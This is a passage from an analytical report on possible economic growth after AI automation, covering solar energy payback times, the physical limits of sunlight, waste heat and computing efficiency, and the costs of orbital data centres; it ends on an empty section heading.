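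The first stage seems optimistic for electricity, because AI advice does not shorten a turbine's delivery time or give a country more electricians, although it could help new workers learn the trade faster. The second stage agrees well with the input-output results. The third relies on technology that nobody has built and on comparisons with living cells such as bacteria, which show that fast copying is physically possible but don't make steel or transmission lines.

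### Tasks that machines cannot do

Full automation is a strong assumption, since even a few tasks that still need people could hold up the rest of production. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do these. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. That is a little over four doublings, which would take roughly a decade at the pace estimated for the transition. By then, engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

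The arithmetic is sound, but the argument assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. If robots turned out to be poor at repairing high-voltage equipment, for example, millions of former accountants could not immediately take over that job. The result also depends on the share of tasks that people must keep. If they had to keep one task in five, production could grow only fivefold, just over two doublings, before labour became scarce again.

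Only the human tasks in mining, manufacturing, construction and power supply matter for this calculation, because an economy can build solar panels without automating babysitting, singing or the courts. Robots have so far replaced people in only a small part of the tasks that matter.

### Why many economists expect slower growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews the arguments for and against such growth, defines it as growth about ten times faster than today's. For the world economy, that means around 30% a year, or doubling every two to three years. Most of the estimates above reach that level, even when people consume much of the output.

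Standard growth theory can predict even faster growth. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, growth keeps accelerating in basic models once AI fully automates labour, because a larger economy also produces more new ideas. The input-output calculation does not depend on new ideas, so its growth rate stays constant. Epoch AI considers the theoretical argument strong but warns that further bottlenecks may already be holding growth down.

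The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over a decade. As Binder points out, that estimate essentially assumes that AI keeps the abilities it had in 2023. It is a forecast for limited automation, so it doesn't conflict with a calculation for full automation.

GDP and physical output can also grow at very different rates. Suppose manufactured goods make up a fifth of spending and their output grows by 70% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. GDP would grow by about 16% a year at first. If goods then became so cheap that people spent a smaller share of their income on them, GDP growth would slow even though the number of power plants kept rising just as fast.

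Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. The economy would reach that size in about 115 years at 3% growth, but in only five if it doubled every year. The technical series estimates mineral costs only for economies up to ten times today's size. Up to that point, more expensive copper and iron ore barely slow growth, partly because aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. None of the calculations cover an economy 30 times today's size, which would need poorer ores and more substitutes.

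A lack of demand probably wouldn't stop growth early on. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growth beyond that would depend on people wanting much more than the rich have now, or on rivalry between countries and companies.

The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on an online forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right. The input-output data make a doubling time of one to three years credible if machines can do all industrial work and companies can get permission to build, but they can't show when robots will be able to do that work.

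## How fast solar power could grow and how cheap it could become

In Binder's calculations for an automated economy without fossil fuels, solar electricity limits growth more than any other industry, because panels take so long to return the energy used to make them. In June 2026 Binder published a design for a solar power system that would return the energy used to build it in about ten days. If something like it worked, energy would stop being the main limit on how fast such an economy could grow. This would not settle how much the electricity would cost, because most of the price of solar power today comes from things other than energy.

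### Energy payback with today's panels

Energy payback time is how long a solar power system takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute, gives 0.9 years for a European-made system in southern Europe and 1.1 years in northern Europe. Manufacturers have shortened it partly by using less silicon, which fell from 16 grams per watt in 2004 to about 2 in 2024. The next edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) still gives about a year.

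*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual way to count the energy used to build a solar system and the energy it produces. It includes the panel, cabling, mounting frame, inverter and installation, but no batteries. It measures both in primary energy, the fuel that an ordinary power system would burn. If power stations turn 40% of their fuel into electricity, each kilowatt-hour from a panel counts as 2.5 kWh.

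This matters for an economy that runs entirely on solar power. If a panel factory uses only electricity, the method multiplies its consumption by the same factor of 2.5, and the payback time stays at one year. If the factory burns coal and would need the same amount of energy if it ran on electricity, the payback time becomes 2.5 years. Binder's estimate from the American tables, 1.57 years, lies between the two.

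*Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026) bases its data for silicon panels on 83 factory assessments from French tenders, which cover about 9% of the world's panel manufacturing capacity. Companies that bid in such tenders may have cleaner factories than average.

Even so, an energy payback time of about a year allows fast growth. Solar capacity has been growing by about 27% a year, and at that rate building new panels takes roughly a quarter of the energy that existing panels produce. Other limits slow growth before the energy needed to build panels does. ITRPV (2026), a yearly roadmap by solar manufacturers and researchers, estimates that companies shipped 706 GW of panels in 2025, hardly more than the year before, although factories could have made about 1,460 GW.

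### A system designed to be copied quickly

Binder shortens the payback time mainly by giving up durability. Much of a present-day panel's weight is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. When a power supply doubles every few weeks, nearly all panels are new, so Binder designs every component to last one year and be as light as possible.

| Part | Design | Energy to make it, per watt delivered |
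|---|---|---|
| Panels | Plastic film containing two thin layers of perovskite, which robots unroll and staple to the ground | 0.154 MJ |
| Cables, converters and lines | Copper cables, light electronic converters and a 1,000 km aluminium line on steel towers | 0.572 MJ |
| Storage | Iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron to store energy and let the iron rust to release it | 0.174 MJ |
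| **Total** | | **0.900 MJ** |

The film weighs about 100 grams per square metre, whereas a panel today weighs nearly 12 kg. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 W per square metre over day and night. If the film converts 25% of this and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 W. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, or 0.102 MJ per watt delivered. The figure in the table is higher because the system needs extra film to make up for losses in the line and in the batteries, which return only about 55% of the energy they take in.

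A watt is one joule per second, so a system that takes 0.90 MJ per watt to build returns that energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. A payback time of one year corresponds to 31.5 MJ per watt, 35 times as much.

Cables, converters and lines account for almost two-thirds of the energy, so distance affects the result more than panel quality does. With storage, the payback time is 4.3 days if factories stand next to the panels and 28 days if the power travels 3,000 km. Batteries increase the energy needed at short distances but reduce it at long ones, because without them a line has to carry the whole midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

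Better manufacturing could improve on these figures, but separating a metal from its ore takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can avoid. If every material in the 1,000 km design took only its minimum, the payback time would be 3.4 days. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum for their metals.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure includes the energy used for materials, manufacture and installation, but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories. This omission hardly matters in today's economy, because the energy used to build a smelter is spread over several decades of output. It would matter more in an economy that doubles every two weeks, because most smelters would have been running for only a few weeks.

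Binder measures this with a breakeven time for each kind of plant, which is how long it must run before its products contain as much energy as the plant itself. An aluminium smelting cell that Binder sizes to last one year takes 2.6 TJ to build. It makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, containing about 62 TJ, so it breaks even after about 16 days.

If the economy grows at a rate λ per day, the average plant is 1/λ days old. Spreading the energy in the plants over so short a time adds 154λ days to the payback time. The number 154 comes from multiplying each step's share of the 10.4 days by its breakeven time and adding up the results for 36 processes. Aluminium smelting, transmission towers and power chips contribute about 60% of it. Since growth cannot be faster than 1 divided by the payback time:

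λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

The solution is λ = 0.054, or growth of 5.4% a day. The doubling time is 0.69/0.054, or about 13 days. At that pace, 56% of the electricity goes into new solar systems and 44% into the factories that make them.

Delays slow growth further, because the energy spent on a smelter could otherwise have built panels that would already be producing power. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most plants, up to five weeks for those that run hottest, and a few days for materials to move through the supply chain.

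| Distance | Storage | Energy payback (days) | Doubling time (days) | Doubling time with delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | No | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| 0 km | Yes | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km | No | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km | Yes | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

Even if transport between factories delays materials by twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month in all four designs.

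The factories are harder to assess, because Binder had Anthropic's Claude model estimate their size and construction time. As a check, Binder also ran the calculation with the amount of equipment American industry uses today, which lengthened the doubling time from 13 to 32 days. The construction times look more doubtful, because they imply that robots could build a plant for power chips within weeks, while a memory chip factory now takes about two years. If every factory took a year to build, the same method would give a doubling time of about 50 days. If each finished solar system instead waited six months for a permit before producing power, the doubling time would be about two months. The result is sensitive to delays, but even these doubling times are far shorter than the 1.1 years that solar's present payback time allows.

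### Materials

Binder also compares the materials in the design with known reserves, meaning deposits that companies could profitably mine today. The last column divides these reserves by the amount needed per terawatt. For comparison, the world now uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 18 TW.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at |
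|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would run short first, after fewer than two doublings of present energy use. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and chemists could probably find a perovskite without caesium. Binder writes that copper would become a limit only after panels covered most of the world's land. The table suggests an earlier limit, since even the 1,500 million tonnes of copper in known resources, a broader category than reserves, would run out at 1,700 TW, almost a hundred times the world's present energy use, when panels covered less than a third of the land.

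The table shows the materials for one set of equipment, which has to be replaced after a year. Without recycling, an 18 TW system would use up the caesium reserves in about three years and the iodine reserves in four. A real system would have to recycle nearly all of its caesium and iodine.

Today's panels face a different limit, the supply of silver. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025* reports that panels shipped in 2025 contained over 7,200 tonnes of silver, about 21% of the world's supply. At the same amount per watt, making five times as many panels a year would take more than the world's entire supply. Manufacturers expect to cut silver use by about a third by 2036 and are also starting to replace silver with copper.

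### Short lifetimes, bad weather and waste

Nobody has built this system, and nobody has yet shown that two of its parts can last a year. Perovskite cells degrade when moisture reaches them, and the film's protective barriers are only about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on each side. The best small laboratory cells of this type convert 28% of sunlight, so 25% for film covering whole fields is ambitious. The roadmap projects mass production around 2027 for panels that stack a second cell on silicon, but these are much sturdier than the film. The catalyst that helps the iron-air battery discharge has so far run for hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year.

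Early failures would have a modest effect on the energy the system delivers. The film accounts for under two days of the 10.4-day energy payback time. If it lasted only two months, replacing it would take about 3% of the system's output, though robots would have to lay every field again six times a year. If the battery's catalyst failed, using a simpler one would lower the share of energy recovered from 55% to about 50%.

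Weather is a bigger problem. The design's batteries hold about 12 hours of output, enough for a night but not a cloudy week. Each extra day of storage would add 3.8 days to the 10.4-day payback time, so three extra days would roughly double it. *The Economic Impacts of Clean Power* (Arkolakis and Walsh, 2024) reports that a 1 kW panel in the United States produces about 4 kWh a day on average but only 2 kWh in midwinter. Installing twice as much film to cover the winter would lengthen the payback time to about 13 days. Factories near the equator would need less extra film, and some factories could stop work on dark days.

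Supplying today's world electricity this way would create an enormous amount of waste, because it would take about 120,000 km² of film, nearly the area of England, and all of it would have to be replaced every year. Perovskites of this kind contain lead, which could leak into the soil from torn film. Replacing the film would use only about 3% of the energy it produces, but Binder does not count the additional energy and machines needed to collect and recycle it. A society that wanted to keep its power supply constant, rather than expand it, would probably prefer longer-lasting panels.

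### Why two weeks is not a forecast

Solar panels installed by the end of 2024 produced about 240 GW on average. If output doubled every 16 days, reaching 18 TW would take just over six doublings, or about 100 days. At the recent growth rate of 27% a year, it would take 18 years. The 16-day doubling time gives only an upper limit on growth, because it assumes that robots do all the work, that factories for film and iron-air batteries already exist, and that every kilowatt-hour goes into expanding the system.

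It also leaves out most of the economy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have longer supply chains than panels, and Binder accepts that they might grow more slowly. With existing production methods, even if energy were free, the whole automated economy could double only about every five and a half months. So even if solar power could double every two weeks, slower growth in other industries would soon limit it.

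This also makes the design's weak points less important. If solar power took two months to double instead of two weeks, it would still double faster than the rest of industry. The case for solar power as a basis for very fast growth therefore only requires engineers to cut the payback time from more than a year to a few months, which seems much easier to believe than the design's exact figure.

### Learning curves

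The price of solar panels has fallen by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of the total number made. Philipps and Warmuth put the decline at 26.7% per doubling, and ITRPV puts it at 26% for the years 1976 to 2025. For nuclear fusion, Tang and colleagues expected a decline of only 2% to 8% per doubling.

The learning rate depends on the period measured. It has been 40.8% since 2006, partly because companies built too many factories, which made prices fall steeply in 2023 and 2024. Prices then rose by a cent to 9 cents per watt in 2025, after China restricted new factories. Prices that barely cover costs can't keep falling at the same pace unless costs fall too.

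In 2020 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, worked out how much learning from experience could lower the cost of solar power if the world produced 5,000 times as much solar energy. That is about 12 doublings, since 2¹² is 4,096.

| Learning rate | Cost left after 12 doublings | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8¹² = 0.069 | about 15-fold |
| 26% | 0.74¹² = 0.027 | about 37-fold |
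| 30% | 0.7¹² = 0.014 | about 75-fold |

(Shulman's 75-fold figure allows for slightly more than 12 doublings.) A 37-fold fall would lower the price of a panel from $90 per kilowatt to about $2.40. Nobody could make today's kind of panel for that, since Arkolakis and Walsh estimate that the silicon, aluminium and copper in a 700 W panel cost about $20, or $29 per kilowatt, without counting the glass. To follow the curve for long, manufacturers would have to switch to something much lighter, such as thin film, or the materials would have to become far cheaper.

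For learning to keep lowering solar prices, people also have to buy the added output. At a learning rate of 26%, demand has to double each time the price falls by 26%, which requires a price elasticity of about −2.3. Shulman cites long-run elasticities for electricity of around −0.3 to −0.4 for households and close to −1 for industry. Solar power can grow faster than these elasticities imply while it replaces fossil fuels, but after that, falling prices alone would not create enough demand to multiply output by thousands. Shulman concludes that demand would have to grow for some other reason, such as AI and robots that make energy much more useful.

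### Cheap power in an ordinary economy

Arkolakis and Walsh, economists at Yale and Columbia, estimate what cheap solar power would do for the United States by 2040, assuming no special role for AI. They consider panels with eight hours of battery storage, enough to store solar power for use through the night.

| Cost per kilowatt of solar power | 2024 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | $145 | $40 |
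| Batteries | $1,100 | $160 |
| Everything else | $900 | $370 |
| **Total** | **$2,145** | **$570** |

Panels are already such a small part of the total cost that even free ones would lower it by only 7% from its 2024 level. By 2040, land, labour and regulation make up more than half of the total. Arkolakis and Walsh therefore doubt it will fall below $200 to $300 even in the very long run.

Given these costs, the projected price of electricity is what solar farms would have to charge to repay the investment. If the market price were higher, more companies would build solar farms and push it down. The projected price averages $27 per megawatt-hour, with about $17 in the cheapest places and over $35 in crowded ones. Wholesale prices would fall by 20% in parts of the Midwest and by up to 80% in Texas, California and much of the West. Household prices would fall by a smaller percentage, since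 generation makes up only 62% of the average retail price.

Real wages, however, rise by only 2% to 3%. The direct effect in each industry is roughly:

rise in wages = (spending on electricity ÷ spending on wages) × fall in the price of electricity

Aluminium smelters spend 88 cents on electricity for every dollar of wages, but employers in large cities spend an average of only 2.6 cents. If the price of electricity halves, these city employers save 1.3 cents per dollar of wages. Employers competing for workers then pass the saving on as higher wages. Across the country, the direct gain in wages is 1.8%, and extra spending by richer customers raises it to 2.6%.

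The gain could be larger over several decades. Since the 1970s, companies have put much of their research into using less energy. They could move that research to other things if energy came from equipment that anyone could keep building instead of fuel that runs out. Arkolakis and Walsh estimate that this could raise American productivity growth from 1% a year to between 1.2% and 1.4%. They call this estimate more speculative. Even the higher rate is well within the range of ordinary growth.

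### Why automation would change the result

Cheap electricity has a limited effect in this model because the economy still needs people. As power becomes cheaper, new firms open and compete for a limited number of workers, which raises wages until opening another firm is no longer profitable. If robots could do the work, firms could build more of them instead, and growth would be limited by the time needed to make robots, factories and power plants. At the growth rates Binder calculates, an automated solar economy would be 1.6 times as large after one year, or 4.5 times as large if energy were free.

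Solar panels generate the energy used to make them much sooner than they earn back their cost, which also suggests that solar power could become much cheaper. A kilowatt of panels in a typical American location would produce about 1,460 kWh a year. At Arkolakis and Walsh's price of $27 per megawatt-hour, it would earn $39 a year, so the owner would need over 14 years to recover $570, even without interest. The panels generate the energy used to make them in about a year. Most of the cost beyond that energy is for labour, equipment, land and permits. Automation could remove the labour and make the equipment much cheaper, which would bring the two payback times closer together.

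Cheaper energy would then also do more to lower its own cost. In Shulman's example, energy makes up 20% of the cost of solar power. Halving the price of energy lowers the cost of new panels by 10%. Cheaper panels make energy cheaper again, which lowers the cost of panels by about another 1%, and the effect soon dies out. If energy made up 80% of the cost, halving its price would lower the cost of panels by 40%, and later savings would also be much larger.

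Land would remain expensive because robots can't make more of it, and governments would still decide where anyone could build. Electricity might also be expensive during the fastest growth, even if producing it took little labour. When a kilowatt-hour invested in new panels and factories can yield two within weeks, its owner has a strong reason not to sell it cheaply for home heating. Prices would probably fall furthest after growth slowed and owners had fewer profitable ways to reinvest their power.

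## Physical limits: sunlight, fuel, waste heat and space

An economy whose energy supply doubled every year or two would eventually run into limits that no invention can remove. The Earth receives a fixed amount of sunlight, holds a finite amount of fuel, and warms if people release more heat than it now sheds. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) compare these limits with current world energy use, which they put at 633 EJ a year, or about 20 TW. Robert Nachtrieb is at the MIT Sloan business school, and Steven Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

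| Limit | Size | Compared with present use |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 5.5 million EJ a year | 8,600 times |
| Extra heat that would bring Earth's surface to 100°C | 14 million EJ a year | 22,000 times |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 15.8 trillion EJ in total | 25 billion years' supply |
| The Sun's whole output | 12 quadrillion EJ a year | 19 trillion times |

The last row comes up often in discussions of the far future because of two papers from the 1960s. In one, published in 1964, Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astronomer interested in detecting signals from other civilisations, sorted them by energy use. Type I used about as much as humanity did then, roughly 4 TW. Type II used the whole output of its star, and Type III that of its galaxy. Kardashev calculated that humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years if its energy use grew by 1% a year. Later writers, including Nachtrieb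 and Smith, redefined Type I as using all the energy available on a planet.

The physicist Freeman Dyson had already suggested what a Type II civilisation might look like in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). He imagined taking Jupiter apart and spreading the material around the Sun in a shell two or three metres thick. He later explained that he meant a swarm of separate objects, not a solid sphere. Dismantling Jupiter would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. A structure built only to collect sunlight would need far less material. A layer surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance would weigh about 40% as much as the Moon if it weighed 100 grams per square metre, like the plastic film in Binder's solar design.

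### How long growth would take to reach the limits

If energy use grows at a constant rate *r*, then after *t* years it is:

use = present use × e^(*rt*)

Setting use equal to the limit and solving for *t* gives:

time to a limit = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ *r*

The sunlight limit is 8,600 times the starting level. Since ln(8,600) is about 9.1, continuous growth of 15% a year reaches it in 9.1 ÷ 0.15, or about 61 years. Deuterium is a stock, so its calculation adds up all the fuel used until the limit is reached.

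| Limit | At 1% a year | At 2.1% (the average since 1964) | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 910 years | 420 | 61 |
| Surface at 100°C | 1,000 | 470 | 67 |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 940 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,430 | 204 |

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate when the speed of light would end such growth. To keep growing at 15% a year, a civilisation spread evenly through space would have to push its boundary outwards faster than light once its radius passed 20 light-years, which would happen after about 240 years.

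These times depend on the logarithm of the limit, so even a much lower limit shortens them only modestly. Nobody could capture all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If panels covered all the land and delivered 40 W per square metre, as Binder's film does at a sunny site, they would supply about 6,000 TW, or 300 times present energy use. That is almost 30 times less than the total sunlight, but growth of 15% a year would reach it only 23 years sooner.

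The growth rate matters much more, and 15% is a poor choice for the world as a whole. Nachtrieb and Smith take it from the recent growth in data centres' consumption, which they treat as AI's, and apply it to all energy use. If data centres' consumption alone grew by 15% a year from its 2025 level of about 1.7 EJ, it would reach the sunlight limit in about 100 years. The paper also projects that AI will use as much electricity as everything else by about 2050, but at the paper's own growth rates, 15% for AI and 2.9% for electricity, this would happen closer to 2060.

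Nachtrieb and Smith also don't explain why growth would stay at 15% for a century. They list several things that could slow it, such as rising electricity prices and more efficient chips, but their simulation leaves these out and fixes the growth rates in advance. In the IEA's Base Case, growth in data centres' electricity use falls to about 5% a year between 2030 and 2035. But 15% would be slow for the automated economy that Binder describes. The sunlight limit is 13 doublings away, so energy use that doubled every year would reach it in 13 years. The formula is useful for converting a growth rate into a date, but it doesn't predict the rate.

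### Waste heat becomes a problem long before fusion fuel runs out

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and a warmer planet radiates more. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the rate at which a surface radiates energy rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is measured in kelvins (K) from absolute zero.

Nachtrieb and Smith use this law to find the energy use that would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. Their result of 67 years fits a starting temperature of 255 K (−18°C), which is how warm the Earth appears from space. The surface is warmer, at about 288 K, because greenhouse gases trap heat. Starting from 288 K gives 62 years. Either way, people would be in serious trouble decades earlier, so it is more useful to work out how much energy use would warm the Earth by 1°C.

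The Earth absorbs about 3.8 million EJ of sunlight a year and radiates the same amount of energy. Warming by 1°C from 255 K is an increase of 1/255, which raises radiation by about 4/255, or 1.6%. The extra radiation is 60,000 EJ a year, or 1,900 TW, which is 95 times present energy use.

That figure is too high because it ignores feedbacks. A warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that doubling the CO₂ in the air adds about 3.9 W of heating per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3°C, so each degree of warming takes about 1.3 W per square metre. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that comes to about 660 TW, or 33 times present energy use. By the same arithmetic, the heat from today's energy use warms the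 planet by about 0.03°C, far less than the CO₂ released does.

If all energy use grew by 15% a year, its waste heat would cause 1°C of warming after 23 years. At the historical growth rate of 2.1%, that would take about 160 years.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses simple climate models to estimate that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula also gives 1,000 years at 1%, but this agreement is only a partial check because both papers rely on the same law of radiation. The estimate for 1°C has better support, since it depends on a warming effect that climate scientists have studied closely.

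Waste heat would limit the use of fusion long before fuel did. If fusion supplied all energy and its use grew by 15% a year, Earth's surface would reach 100°C before people had used 0.001% of the deuterium in the oceans. If fusion instead stayed at 660 TW, the deuterium would last about 760 million years. This assumes reactors that run on deuterium alone, which is considerably harder than fusing it with tritium.

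Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation leaves out waste heat. It starts with AI's own energy demand, and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. Fusion then expands until the deuterium runs out in 2200. The paper's own heat formula implies that AI's energy use would heat the surface to 100°C by around 2130.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion plants, because most of the sunlight they turn into electricity would have warmed the ground anyway. Pale ground is an exception. If desert sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, a panel at a site that receives an average of 200 W per square metre absorbs an extra 50 W per square metre, which is more than the 40 W of electricity that Binder's film would deliver there. A very large solar economy would therefore cause less warming if it put its panels on dark land or water, or brightened other surfaces to compensate.

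### The least energy a calculation can take

More efficient computers would allow more AI within the same heat limit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

minimum heat per bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the computer's absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

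Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, describes a modern AI rack that performs 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 120 kW. That is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 84 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers erases more than one bit, though how many depends on the circuit. The rack uses about 5 million times the minimum if each operation erases 16 bits, and about 84,000 times if each erases 1,000, which may be more realistic for ordinary circuits.

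If chips keep improving by 40% a year, as they have recently, they will reach Landauer's limit in 34 to 46 years. They will probably stop improving at that rate much earlier, because wires, memory and the need for reliable signals all take energy that Landauer's formula leaves out. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

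Even without better chips, the heat limit would allow a very large amount of AI. A worker-equivalent that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Binder assumes, would draw 240 W on the rack that van Berkel describes. The 660 TW that would warm the Earth by 1°C could run nearly three trillion worker-equivalents, or more than 300 for every person alive, if no energy went to anything else. An automated economy would probably reach the heat limit by making and moving things rather than by running AI.

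### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to move AI into space, where sunlight is stronger and there is no local opposition. In a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, a satellite can stay in sunlight nearly all the time. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 W per square metre, almost seven times the average over day and night at a sunny site on the ground.

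SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. The application went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies in the United States. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) defends the plan as a way to meet surging demand for AI with abundant solar energy and radiative cooling.

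The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Marcia Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Eight other companies have similar plans, but the FCC has approved only SpaceX's.

The Starmind constellation's satellites will be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The first model should produce up to 150 kW, and prototypes will fly in 2027 at the earliest, according to Schock (2026) in *Starmind AI1*. A million of these satellites would have a peak output of 150 GW, slightly less than the 174 GW of computing equipment that the IEA expects on the ground in 2030. A true Type II civilisation would use about 2.5 quadrillion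 times the constellation's peak output.

Google has started much smaller with Project Suncatcher, which put a prototype satellite into orbit on 1 October 2026. The satellite, built with the Earth-imaging company Planet, carries four of Google's AI chips (TPUs) to test how well they withstand launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). It had returned its first AI response by the end of the month (Beals 2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

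Google had already tested a TPU in a proton beam on the ground to simulate radiation in orbit. A shielded chip would receive about 750 rads over five years, which Google's researchers considered acceptable. The prototype can show whether the chips survive, but it has only four, too few to learn much about the cost of running thousands.

### Cooling and weight

A satellite has to radiate away all its waste heat because a vacuum can't carry heat off. A perfect radiator at 370 K (97°C) emits about 1,060 W per square metre from each side. Van Berkel calculates on this basis that a 40 kW satellite needs 38 square metres of radiating surface, or a 19-square-metre panel that radiates from both sides. A 100 kW satellite would need 94 square metres of radiating surface.

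In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a larger figure of 250 square metres of radiator for 100 kW of computing in the base case. Turyshev assumes a cooler radiator, at 350 K, with an imperfect surface and a partly blocked view of space. Such a radiator sheds only about 650 W per square metre and also absorbs heat from the Sun and the Earth.

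SpaceX's design has a 110-square-metre radiator for 150 kW, according to Schock. If both sides radiate, and the surface and obstructions are the same as for Turyshev's radiator, it would have to run at about 80°C, or hotter if it absorbs outside heat. That is hot for cooling chips, though perhaps workable. Raising a radiator's temperature from 77 to 112°C (350 to 385 K) shrinks the area it needs by about a third, so chips that tolerate heat would save a lot of weight.

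Estimates of the total weight differ even more. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, assumes 10 kg of satellite per kilowatt of computing. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg, of which solar panels, batteries and radiators make up 29 kg. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes to save weight by spreading the chips and radiators over the same area as the solar panels, so heat does not have to travel to a separate radiator. The proposed satellite would produce 16 MW, about a hundred times as much as SpaceX's first model.

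### Whether it could be cheaper than a site on the ground

The cost of launching one gigawatt of computing depends on both weight and launch price:

| Launch price | At 10 kg per kW | At 40 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| About $3,400 per kg (SpaceX's current Falcon 9 rocket) | $34 billion | $136 billion |
| $200 per kg (expected for its successor, Starship) | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Van Berkel estimates that building a 1 GW data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion, so a $2 billion launch would be a modest expense. A company would have to buy the chips in either case, but in orbit it would avoid paying for electrical equipment, cooling, land and construction, which come to roughly $27 billion to $41 billion in van Berkel's figures. It would also save about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, so free sunlight is a fairly small part of the advantage.

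Satellites also wear out sooner, lasting about five years, whereas buildings and substations could serve several generations of chips. If the ground equipment lasts 15 years, a five-year share of the savings, including electricity, is $12 billion to $17 billion. At 40 kg per kilowatt and $200 per kilogram, launch would cost $8 billion of that. The rest would cover the satellites only if SpaceX could build them for about $100 to $200 per kilogram, excluding chips. At Musk's figure for satellite weight, the company could spend $1,000 to $1,500 per kilogram.

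Turyshev reaches a similar conclusion without spreading costs over time. At 40 kg per kilowatt, building and launching a satellite can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The Falcon 9's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which drew on a study funded by the European Space Agency, also concludes that orbital data centres are feasible today but not yet competitive on cost.

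The best commercial argument for computing in orbit may be speed, since an AI company facing a long wait for a grid connection might pay far more to get computing sooner. SpaceX would first have to make Starship cheap and fly it very often. Replacing a million 150 kW satellites every five years would take between 4 and 16 Starship launches a day, depending on the satellites' weight, compared with 12 to 16 Falcon launches a month in 2025. Musk expects space to be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years, but in a securities filing quoted by van Berkel, the company warns that the timeline for reaching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

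### Answering questions is easier than training

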